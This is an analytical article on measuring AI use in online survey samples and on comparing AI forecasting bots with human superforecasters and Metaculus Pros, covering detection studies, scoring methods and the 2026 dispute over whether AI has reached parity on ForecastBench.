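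The largest count so far is *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), which recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. It detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less on the other platforms. The flagged responses looked more like older scripted bots than language models. Prolific's chief executive cites the study in an open letter, *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), and argues that inattentive people are the more immediate problem.

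Prolific has a stake in that conclusion, since it funded the study, built the detector and employs the lead author. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood objects that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the detector. In testing, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by five agents and none of the 124 completed by people. Samples of that size can't rule out error rates of around 2%, and they don't show whether the detector would catch other agents. The study may have found only crude bots because capable agents are rare, or because the detector missed them.

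Another 2026 study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found much higher rates. Across seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If the tests detect every agent, the correction gives AI shares of about 4% to 40%. The two studies used different tests and may have used different platforms. People at home may also pay less attention than people in a laboratory, which would raise the online false-positive rate above 2.4% and make the corrected shares too high. It is unclear which study is more accurate.

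False alarms have already happened. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* followed an earlier suggestion by the same researchers that bots might have entered one of their Prolific datasets. They had based this on patterns in response times, but after another researcher criticized the method, they conceded that the patterns weren't sufficient evidence.

Platforms mainly respond by checking identities and monitoring behaviour. CloudResearch requires participants on its Connect platform to show government ID with a matching selfie, and it analyses their mouse movements and typing. Prolific also verifies ID, and since February 2026 it has offered a bot check with a guarantee that researchers get back twice the cost of any response in which the check detects an agent. An ID check doesn't stop an account's owner from asking a chatbot for every answer, so Prolific released a separate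 check for AI-written text in May 2025.

### Why the published rates don't form a trend

| Study | Crowd and date | Task and sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, about 1 June 2023 | 46 summaries of medical abstracts | Text a classifier attributed to AI | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, 3 July 2023 | Same task, 168 workers | Text a classifier attributed to AI | 33–35% |
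| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Prolific, May–July 2025 | Three studies, 928 participants | Answers that didn't match the keystrokes | About 9% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, July–August 2025 | Privacy survey, 50 participants | Suspicious pasting or self-report | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, July–August 2025 | Same survey, 49 participants | Suspicious pasting or self-report | 84% |
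| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Ten platforms, early 2026 | One survey, 5,200 respondents | Agents only | 1% or less, but 11–16% on Mechanical Turk |

The studies behind the Prolific figures measured different things, so the fall from a third in 2023 to 9% in 2025 and 1% or less in 2026 doesn't show that people almost stopped using AI. Veselovsky and colleagues chose summarizing because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, while Xu and Malkin mostly asked for opinions. The 2023 studies detected AI use from wording, the 2025 ones mainly from typing and pasting, and the 2026 one counted only agents. Participants in the keystroke study had also faced deterrents.

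Small samples add noise. Xu and Malkin's 8% is four people out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 19%. Results from the same survey in the same summer also differed tenfold between platforms, so a trend across studies from different platforms could reflect where researchers recruited.

Velutharambath and colleagues' survey might look like another data point, but its unit is the researcher. They collected responses from 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. The 44 who had noticed AI-generated responses were among 100 who had collected free text from crowds. The 44% is therefore the share of these researchers who had ever noticed AI use, and it would be the same whether AI wrote 1% of their data or half of it. (Nine of the 155 admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.)

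The researchers' warning signs weren't all reliable either. Of the 44, 28 cited unusually fast completion. In Veselovsky and colleagues' later study, workers who admitted using AI took 22% less time than the others. But Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took longer, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

To find a trend, researchers would have to repeat the same task on the same platform under the same rules and remeasure the detector's error rates each time. Even then, the trend would apply only to that kind of task. On a multiple-choice comprehension question that current chatbots answer correctly, 67% of the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI were right, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin think some people had AI write their text but carelessly answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. An AI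 share measured on written answers may therefore be wrong for labels, which people usually give by clicking.

### What bans and obstacles cost

On 23 July 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues randomly divided 720 Prolific workers into nine groups for the same summarizing task. Some workers received no instruction about AI, some were asked to use their own words, and some were asked directly not to use ChatGPT or other AI. The abstract appeared as ordinary text, as an image, or on a page that blocked copying and pasting. The classifier estimated AI use at 27.6% among workers who got ordinary text and no request, and at about 16% among those who were asked directly not to use AI and got either the image or the blocked page. Asking people to use their own words made almost no difference.

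Directly asking workers not to use AI, with no other measure, lowered the classifier's estimate of AI use only from 27.6% to 24.0%, but it cut the share of workers who admitted using AI from 15.8% to 3.0%. These figures are rough because each group had about 80 workers, but the request seems to have discouraged people from admitting AI use more than from using it. An evaluator who judged a ban by self-reports would therefore overestimate its success.

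Summaries that the classifier attributed to AI kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, against 31% for those it attributed to people. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), the published version of the study, reports that directly asking workers not to use AI reduced keyword retention by 5.8%. Less AI use can't fully explain this, because the loss was similar among summaries classified as human. The researchers suspect that workers became reluctant to copy phrases from the abstract. If so, such a request can make honest people perform worse, and an AI system compared with them will look better than it should.

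When Xu and Malkin blocked copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI. Also, 29% of responses were useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. The drop in estimated AI use from 84% is hard to interpret, because blocking pasting removes the main evidence of AI use. Xu and Malkin recommend recording what people paste without preventing it.

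They also recommend asking participants not to use AI, although their own test on Prolific was inconclusive. None of the 50 participants who were asked were flagged, compared with four of the 50 who were not asked. The request is easy to add and may stop some agents. In their February 2026 test of three commercial agents, Claude's completed 17 of 30 ordinary surveys but none of the 30 that asked participants not to use AI. Perplexity's completed 21 of the ordinary surveys and seven of those with the request, while Gemini's declined every survey. Asking about AI use afterwards also helped. The agents reported that AI had been involved in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed across all versions.

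Heavier controls can also change how people behave. Rilla and colleagues warn that participants who suspect AI is present may become less trusting or cooperative, for example when they think their partner in a game is a chatbot. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest moving a study to a laboratory or a supervised online session when it depends on unaided human answers and prevention isn't enough.

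## Running a forecasting tournament with both people and bots

An evaluator can avoid much of this guesswork by requiring bots to declare themselves and choosing which people they compete against. Metaculus has run forecasting tournaments this way since 2024. The tournaments are now part of FutureEval, its programme for comparing bots with each other and with the best human forecasters.

### How FutureEval compares bots with people

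In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus reports that outside developers entered 111 of the bots and that it ran the rest itself. A new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed an hour and a half later, which made it hard for developers to step in by hand.

Metaculus also gave ten Pro Forecasters a random third of the questions, 99 of which were scored. It picks Pros for their excellent records on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. They had three days for each question and worked in a private area, where they could discuss each other's forecasts. The bots couldn't see any of this, because a bot that can read a good human forecast can copy it and score well without any skill. For the same reason, when Metaculus designed the series in 2024, it gave the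 bots questions from a public tournament before revealing the crowd's forecast.

The bots and the Pros forecast under different conditions. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half of the three days the Pros had, and Metaculus scored whichever forecasts stood at closing time, so a Pro who answered on the first day and never came back was relying on older news than the bots had. But the Pros had far more time and could correct one another.

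The answer format can also favour either bots or people. On some numeric questions, only a whole number could be right. Some bots put all their probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without making them better forecasters. People couldn't easily do the same, because they draw their distributions by clicking on a screen. Metaculus now converts such questions to a format where forecasters give a probability for each possible answer.

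Metaculus compares the two groups by forming a team from each. The Pro team has all ten Pros, and the bot team has the ten bots that scored best on the questions the Pros did not receive. With 173 entrants, some bots will do well by luck. If Metaculus had picked the ten best bots on the shared questions, the same luck would also have raised their score against the Pros.

A team's forecast on a yes/no question is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score is then

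100 × ln(bot team's probability for the actual outcome / Pro team's probability for it).

If the bot team says 80% and the Pro team says 90%, the bots score −11.8 if the event happens and +69.3 if it doesn't. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The formula uses only the two teams' forecasts, so adding a hundred weak bots would leave the score unchanged, though it would raise everyone else's peer score. New strong bots would change this score by taking places in the top ten.

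The Pros may use AI too, so their team represents skilled people with current tools. In 2025, some of them told Metaculus that learning to work as a team had helped them more than AI had.

### Six rounds against the Pros

The Pro team has led in all six comparisons so far, but its lead in the two from 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) has the latest figures.

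| Round | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Question types |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes/no |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | Yes/no |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes/no, numeric, multiple choice |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | Yes/no, numeric, multiple choice |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | Yes/no, numeric, multiple choice |
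| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −7 to 6 | Yes/no, numeric, multiple choice |

(The summer interval is an approximation calculated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. Metaculus also held a bot tournament in autumn 2025, but the series of Pro comparisons skips that season.)

Suppose two forecasters predict a series of coin flips. If one always says 50% and the other says either 21% or 79% at random, the second will average about −20 against the first. If the second says 42% or 58% instead, the average is about −1.3. On this scale, the bot team's disadvantage shrank from serious to slight between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and the confidence intervals for those two rounds don't overlap.

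The 2026 results don't establish that Pros and bots are tied. The spring interval runs from a Pro lead of almost five points to a bot lead of more than two. The change from spring to summer could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

The bots' apparent decline in early 2025 was probably due more to a change in the question format than to worse bots. In 2024, Metaculus turned numeric questions into yes/no ones, for example by asking whether US GDP growth would exceed 2%. In 2025, it began asking numeric and multiple-choice questions directly. Wilson and Bash, who analysed the first of these rounds for Metaculus, found the bots especially weak on multiple-choice questions.

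| Round | Yes/no | Numeric | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | −9.8 | −8.7 | −37.5 |
| April–June 2025 | −14.8 | −23.2 | −32.9 |
| Spring 2026 | −2.5 | +3.5 | −5.0 |

The bots' score on yes/no questions hardly changed between late 2024 (−8.9) and early 2025 (−9.8), while their overall score nearly doubled in magnitude. The question mix doesn't explain the later recovery, though. The spring 2026 round had only nine multiple-choice questions, compared with 17 in the second quarter of 2025, but its score would still have been about −1.6 with the earlier round's mix. Some of these averages are rough because they are based on very few questions.

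The rule for choosing the bot team changed as well. Until the end of 2024, Metaculus set the team's size by how the bots had performed, and in the last quarter of that year the team was a single bot. Since then it has always taken the top ten. The pool has grown from 45 bots in early 2025 to 274 in summer 2026, so the team is now much more selective. The Pro team has stayed at ten people, but they have had more practice and better tools each year. The scores therefore compare the best current bots with the current Pros, but can't measure how much either side improved.

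In spring, the Pros beat the bots on 64% of the questions, even though the average score difference was close to zero. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, the probability of such a lopsided count would have been about 1%. But the count is a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose that certain events happen 80% of the time. A forecaster who always says 85% will beat one who correctly says 80% on four questions out of five, but will still lose by 0.9 points on average, because the loss on the fifth question is larger than the four wins combined. The bots won less often than the Pros, but many of their wins were larger.

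Individual Pros looked stronger than the team result suggests. When Metaculus ranked Pros and bots together in spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. In summer, Pros took the first four places and six of the top ten, according to Wilson. One possible reason is that the Pros could read each other's forecasts, so each Pro's forecast already contained some of the group's knowledge. The bots hadn't seen each other's work, so combining their forecasts could add more.

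The individual ranking also rewards answering more questions, because Metaculus adds up each entrant's scores. Preseen-Chestnut, a bot that answered only 71 of the 99 questions in spring, came 15th. Its average score would have put it fifth, ahead of six Pros, but that average is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 11 to 35 points.

### What a bot's rank can and can't show

Metaculus enters simple bots of its own, which can't win prizes. Each bot generally searches the news once, puts the results into a standard prompt of about 30 lines, asks one model for five forecasts, and submits a combination of them. Only the model, and occasionally the news search, differs between bots. They show roughly what a model can do with little help from a developer.

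| Round | Bots in the tournament | Best simple bot | Position in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 55 | 4th (GPT-4o) | Top 7% |
| October–December 2024 | 44 | 6th (o1-preview) | Top 14% |
| January–March 2025 | 45 | 1st (o1) | Top 2% |
| April–June 2025 | 96 | 2nd (o3) | Top 2% |
| Autumn 2025 | 134 | 14th | Top 10% |
| Spring 2026 | 173 | 18th (GPT-5.1) | Top 10% |

In autumn 2025, another of Metaculus's bots came 10th, but it used a more elaborate search system, in which the model chooses what to look up next. Spring 2026 was the first round in which none of Metaculus's bots reached the top ten.

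This apparent sudden decline is partly due to the field growing. A bot had to be in the top 23% to make the top ten in late 2024, and in the top 6% in spring 2026. Relative to the size of the field, the best simple bot in spring 2026 ranked higher than the sixth-placed bot of late 2024.

The drop after mid-2025 is more informative, because the best simple bot fell from the top 2% to the top 10%. Metaculus thinks developers have become better at building software around a model, for example to run several searches at once, read the pages that will settle a question and check the answer. Scores are better evidence for this than ranks. Metaculus reports that in autumn 2025 the five best custom bots beat the comparable simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question.

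A bot's rank can fall because it got worse, because its rivals got better or because more of them entered. Metaculus has used its GPT-4o bot as a rough control. In the first four rounds, it came 4th of 55, 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. Its rank number almost doubled between the last two of these rounds, but the number of bots below it rose from one to 14. By contrast, a second control, a bot running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came 13th, 42nd, 34th and 54th, so its rank relative to the size of the field improved steadily after the second round.

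Metaculus caused much of this change in the field by running more of its own bots, 42 in the second quarter of 2025 compared with 11 in the first. That increase accounts for 31 of the 51 additional entrants. Some of its bots ran weak models, and a weak newcomer improves the relative position of every bot that beats it. Metaculus also starts late entrants on 0 points, in the middle of the table, so each one pushes down every bot with a negative total before making any forecasts.

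Even a correct rank measures the whole bot rather than the model inside it. In early 2025, Metaculus's GPT-4o bot came second to last, while a developer's bot that also made its forecasts with GPT-4o came eighth.

### Bots in the Metaculus Cup

The same difficulty affects the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest that bots may enter alongside people. A bot's percentile among the human participants depends heavily on which participants are included. Metaculus gives two percentiles, based on different sets of participants, for its own best bot in three Cups.

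| Cup | Bot's rank | Among all participants | Among those who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th | Top 7% of 551 | Top 73% of 51 |
| Autumn 2025 | 23rd | Top 4% of 539 | Top 55% of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd | Top 3% of 1,130 | Top 61% of 54 |

Between autumn and spring the bot improved relative to all participants and slipped relative to the regular ones. The number of participants had doubled, but most of them answered few questions and so had little chance of a high total. Both percentiles are correct, but the one for regular participants is closer to what people usually mean by "better than human forecasters". (Metaculus used a newer model in spring, so the change doesn't track a single bot.)

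Custom bots have done better. In the spring 2026 Cup, people finished first and second, and a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third. In July, Astral Codex Ten reported that forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August a bot called laertes led with 661 points, the best-placed person had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cited the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance.

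A place at the top of a Cup is still weaker evidence than a long series of head-to-head scores. A Cup has roughly 50 questions, so a single one can change the rankings considerably. In early 2025, Metaculus's o1 bot rose from 34th to 25th of 617 in the Quarterly Cup, the Cup's predecessor, because of one question about how well Metaculus's own bots would place.

The number of bots also affects how often a bot wins. Suppose five people and five bots are equally good and better than everyone else. A bot will win half the time. With 20 such bots, one will win 80% of the time, although none is better than the five people. Anyone reporting that a bot won should therefore also say how many strong bots entered. The autumn 2026 Cup, which Metaculus opened on 28 August, runs until 1 January 2027.

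### A scale with GPT-4o at zero

FutureEval's model leaderboard is meant to measure models independently of the size and quality of the field. Metaculus runs the major models with one fixed prompt on most of its open questions. It then compares the models in pairs, using differences in their log scores, and calculates a skill score for each model from these comparisons. GPT-4o's score is set to zero, so a model with a score of 16 is an estimated 16 points per question better than GPT-4o.

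The choice of GPT-4o as the zero point is arbitrary but harmless. If Metaculus set another model to zero, every score would shift by the same amount and the gaps between scores would stay the same.

How Metaculus combines many pairwise results into one score per model matters more, but its methodology page doesn't specify this. One simple method would be to find the scores whose differences best match the pairwise averages. If model A beat GPT-4o by 10 points on the questions they shared, and model B beat A by 5 points on other questions, B would score 15 points above GPT-4o even if the two had no questions in common. This method also needs a rule for weighting pairs with only a few shared questions, and different rules can give different scores, so reproducing the scale requires the exact procedure.

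Metaculus counts only the forecasts a model makes within a year of its first one. Models tend to forecast worse as their training data goes out of date, so without this rule a model's score would depend on how long Metaculus had kept it running. But the rule also leaves some models with no counted questions in common. For example, GPT-4o started forecasting in 2024, so it shares none with a model that started in 2026. The two can only be compared through models that started between them, and errors can build up across those comparisons.

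The leaderboard also shows scores for people. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* put the Pros at 36.0 and the community prediction at 22.4 when the best model listed, Claude Opus 4.5, had 19.5. The human scores can change, although they look like fixed targets on the chart, because Metaculus calculates them from all the questions that both people and bots have forecast since its first AI model started, and adds new questions as they resolve.

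Such a running average reacts slowly. If the Pros had averaged 34 points on their first 400 questions and 44 on the next 100, perhaps because they had better AI tools, their line would be at 36, understating their current skill and overstating their earlier skill. A different mix of questions could also move the line, since the Pros' lead has tended to be larger on questions that aren't yes/no. The one-year rule applies to the models, while the human lines cover the whole period.

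In May 2026, Metaculus extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that the best simple bot would overtake the Pros around June 2027. In the spring tournament, which had just ended, the bot team finished only 1.25 points behind. The two results are compatible because the leaderboard tests single models with a plain prompt, while the tournament combined the ten best custom bots. Astral Codex Ten tried to reconcile them by assuming that custom bots had a nine-month lead, and estimated a score of about 31 for the best of them in July. A claim that AI trails the Pros by 16 points, or by one, is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of AI system.

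### Adding weaker bots to a crowd

Combining forecasts usually makes them more accurate. Metaculus used the spring data to test whether the bot team should include every bot. It ranked the bots on the questions the Pros hadn't answered, formed teams of different sizes from the top of the list and scored each team against the Pros.

The best bot alone scored −4.5. Teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2, with differences too small to be meaningful. Beyond ten bots, the score worsened until it levelled off at a team size of about 50. The summer round had the same pattern. Wilson reports that the team of the top ten bots scored −0.26 in that round and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. That puts the median of the whole field about as far behind the Pros in 2026 as the selected bot team had been in the first round two years earlier, though on different questions.

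A median protects a crowd's forecast from a few terrible forecasts, but not from a weak typical member or a mistake that many members share. This matters for any public crowd forecast that bots can join freely. Suppose ten Pros join the 274 bots, and all give a higher probability than any bot. The median would move up only five places in the sorted list of bot forecasts, so the ten best forecasters would have almost no influence on the crowd's forecast.

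An evaluator could limit the damage by admitting bots to the aggregate only after they have done well on earlier questions, as Metaculus does for its bot team, or could weight forecasters by their past accuracy. Either way, the evaluator should publish a separate median of the human forecasts, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the crowd improved because the people in it got better at forecasting.

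Each question on Metaculus has a setting for whether bots count towards the community prediction. In September 2025, a contributor to the site's code proposed including bots by default on new questions and leaving existing ones unchanged (lsabor, 2025). Another contributor noted that some of Metaculus's software used this setting to recognise questions from the bot tournaments, which suggests that bots had rarely counted elsewhere. That contributor mentioned 1 January as a possible starting date, and a third asked to wait for the product team's approval. It is unclear whether Metaculus adopted the change.

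If it did, "the community" means people on older questions and a mixture of people and bots on newer ones. Anyone who uses the community prediction as a human baseline should therefore check the setting for every question and be careful with averages that span the change. The community prediction's average peer score has also changed, from 12.9 in Metaculus's analysis of mid-2025 to 14.8 in its analysis of spring 2026. The community prediction may have become more accurate, or the participants it outperforms may have become weaker on average, and we can't tell which from peer scores alone.

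For the autumn 2026 Cup, Metaculus promises to add $2,500 to the prize pool if the community prediction beats a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras. If bots count towards the community prediction on those questions, a win would show that people and bots together had beaten one person, and the people might have lost without the bots.

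## Comparing new AI systems with people measured years earlier

Metaculus keeps its human baseline current by recruiting Pro Forecasters for every comparison. A cheaper method is to measure people once and compare every later AI system with that result, which the later systems can't change. The best-known example in forecasting is ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test of AI systems. Its main human baseline comes from superforecasters who answered questions in July 2024.

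### One round of people, a new round of AI every two weeks

ForecastBench consists of yes/no questions about events that haven't happened yet. Half the score comes from dataset questions, which software generates by filling in a template from a regularly updated data source. One example in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Forecasters answer each dataset question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The other half comes from market questions, which come from Metaculus, Polymarket and two other sites where people forecast or trade. One example is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

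For the human round, the researchers drew 200 questions from the larger set they gave to AI systems. They asked 39 superforecasters to answer 20 random questions each over nine days. From about halfway through, the superforecasters could see each other's forecasts and reasoning, discuss them, and answer more questions. Each question received eight answers on average and at least three. The researchers also paid for a survey of 500 members of the public, which produced about 49 answers per question. They scored the median forecast of each group.

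The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, the public 0.121 and the best AI system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122. All forecasters in this comparison were scored on the same 200 questions, so a simple average was enough to rank them.

July 2024 was 20 months after ChatGPT's launch, so even this snapshot may include some people who consulted a chatbot. Measuring people once stops the share of AI-assisted answers from growing, but doesn't bring it down to zero.

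### Scoring forecasters who answered different questions

 

New AI systems answer different questions from the ones people answered years earlier. The new questions may be easier or harder, which affects raw Brier scores. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that a forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for coin tosses and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who knows only the base rates looks about five times better on the rare events.

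The institute adjusts for question difficulty by subtracting an estimate of it from the forecaster's Brier score on each question. The average of these differences is the forecaster's adjusted score, and lower is better.

The difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market's own price on the day forecasts were due. If the price implied 60% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.16. A forecaster who said 70% has a Brier score of 0.09 and an adjusted score of 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that on these questions the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173.

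Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute uses a two-way fixed-effects model, which treats each Brier score as the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question and random noise. It then finds the forecaster and question numbers that best fit all the scores at once.

Suppose the superforecasters score 0.10 on the 2024 questions and an older AI model scores 0.14 on the same ones. On the 2026 questions, the older model scores 0.18 and a new model scores 0.15. The calculation attributes the older model's worse score to harder questions, so it subtracts 0.04 from the new model's score. This gives the new model an estimated score of 0.11 on the 2024 questions, almost as good as the superforecasters' 0.10.

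But the older model may have declined partly because its knowledge was out of date. If that accounts for 0.02 of the decline, the new questions are only 0.02 harder, and the new model's equivalent score is 0.13. Ageing models can therefore make new questions look harder, and new models look better, than they are. To limit this effect, the institute stops using a model to estimate difficulty a year after its training data ends. The comparison between 2024 and 2026 then has to go through several models in turn, as comparisons do on Metaculus's model leaderboard. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledged that GPT-4.5, the best AI model on their leaderboard, had answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters.

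The market method avoids this chain, but it assumes that prices were as accurate in 2026 as in 2024. If prices have improved, perhaps because AI systems now trade, a new system has to forecast better than the superforecasters did to earn the same adjusted score.

It also assumes that a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same for every kind of question, but Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market when prices were closest to 50%. Half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for improvement. This hardly affects the human baseline. When Dominus used the pattern among strong forecasters to correct for the superforecasters' mix of questions, the superforecasters' adjusted score moved only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

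The institute also tested its method on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. The method's ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for ranking by peer scores and 0.64 for ranking by raw Brier scores.

An evaluator could avoid the adjustment by giving new systems the old questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) did this with the July 2024 set and reported that its system was indistinguishable from the superforecasters. But the answers are now public, so a system may find them by searching the web, or its training data may include them if it was trained later.

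Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a forecasting system on past ForecastBench questions from late 2025 and used four safeguards against leaks, including filtering search results by date and having a second AI model look for later information. Another model audited the search results that got through and flagged 1.5% of them, spread over 14 of the 76 questions for which the system had searched the web. The auditing model may have been wrong about some of the flagged results, and a leaked page doesn't necessarily change a forecast.

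### The 2026 dispute over parity

People began arguing about what beating the snapshot would mean before any system had come close to doing so. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the summary left out the respondents' doubts. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one respondent who pointed out that, with many AI systems tested every two weeks, one would eventually pass by chance. If ten systems each had an independent 10% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass about 65% of the time. Systems that answer the same questions tend to be lucky together, so the real figure would be lower.

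Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that the superforecasters still led the best AI system on market questions in April, by 80.3 to 75.8 on the 0-to-100 scale ForecastBench had by then adopted, where higher is better. It also warned against relying on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. Four Google DeepMind models had ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March, but three had fallen below them by mid-April as more questions resolved.

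*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute on 16 July, compared the overall accuracy of several AI systems with that of the superforecasters and found no statistically significant difference. The p-value was 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the superforecasters would come out at least this far ahead by chance about 41% of the time.

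A high p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equal, because a small or noisy sample can also produce one. The human sample is small for market questions, which make up half the overall score. In the April leaderboard that Murphy reproduces, the superforecasters' score of 80.3 is based on 56 questions and has a 95% confidence interval of 76.3 to 85.8. If the superforecasters had given a 10% chance to an event that the market put at 30%, and it had happened, that one question would have reduced their average advantage over the market by about a third.

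Comparing people and AI on different questions also makes the test less sensitive. Murphy estimates that differences between questions account for 62% of the variation in scores. When everyone answers the same questions, as in 2024, most of that variation cancels out.

The institute also reported that Cassi's system had passed the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI system from a named team to do so, and that 17 submissions now ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. It cautioned that the human forecasts dated from 2024, that the statistical extrapolation was becoming less reliable, and that the confidence intervals overlapped so much that the results were better evidence of parity than of an AI lead.

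Good Judgment responded on 24 July with *Not So Fast*. Its main objection was that the institute had compared constantly improving AI systems with people measured once, two years earlier. The institute had said the same in its caveats, so the two sides disagree mostly about how much this weakens the headline. Superforecasters may well do better today, since they now have better AI tools and Good Judgment says it uses AI throughout its own work, but the age of the baseline alone doesn't show that they would.

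Good Judgment also argued that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to their normal work. Karger and colleagues did include a group stage, but it lasted only a few days. Good Judgment says that even its most basic projects use at least 16 superforecasters per question, twice the average in the 2024 round, and combine their forecasts more carefully.

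ForecastBench scores both people and AI systems on the forecasts they gave at the deadline. It therefore leaves out updating, a skill superforecasters are proud of, but doesn't put them at a disadvantage in the skill it measures. The design favoured people in one respect, as a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post pointed out. It compared a single AI model with the median of a group, which is usually more accurate than any one member. This matters less now that leading systems such as Cassi's combine several models.

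The third objection was about the questions. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about unusual events. Good Judgment replied that some of them, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions. It had also argued in April that developers can now prepare for dataset questions by studying their templates and data sources, whereas the superforecasters saw the questions for the first time. Neither side has measured how much this preparation helps.

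Finally, Good Judgment complained that AI systems might just be copying market prices. Bastani and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. But the superforecasters saw market prices too, and some used them. Whether the AI systems match the superforecasters is a separate question from whether either group improved on those prices.

Good Judgment supported its case with two outside comparisons. The first was a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. The test is narrow, because the Federal Reserve makes just eight scheduled decisions a year. Good Judgment also said that Metaculus's Pros had won every comparison with bots "by a large margin", which was true of some earlier rounds but not of the two in 2026.

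To address this, the institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with updated dataset questions. It doesn't appear to have published any results yet. On 19 November, Alexander still cited the July post as the evidence that AI had caught up on ForecastBench.

If people and current AI systems answer the same questions in the new round, the institute will no longer need to extrapolate from 2024. It will still have to record which AI tools the superforecasters used. Good Judgment fears that the results of another one-off round would also become outdated, so it proposes a continuing competition with regular updates and questions from real decision-makers.

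### Why the superforecasters' published score fell

Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they made no new forecasts. The scale that ForecastBench adopted in March caused the drop.

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced this scale, the Brier Index, because few people know whether a Brier score of 0.086 is good. The index is 100 for perfect foresight and 50 for always answering 50%. For market questions, ForecastBench calculates it as

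(1 − √(C + adjusted score)) × 100,

where C is the average difficulty of all the resolved market questions in the pool. Adding C turns the adjusted score back into something like an ordinary Brier score, the one a forecaster would be expected to get on questions of average difficulty. But the average changes as new questions resolve.

| | 9 April 2026 | 11 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty, C | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
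| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Sum | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Published index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

Dominus worked out the values of C from the published index and confirmed the August value using the institute's data on question difficulty. The pool had become 37% harder by this measure, which lowered the index of every forecaster whose adjusted score stayed the same.

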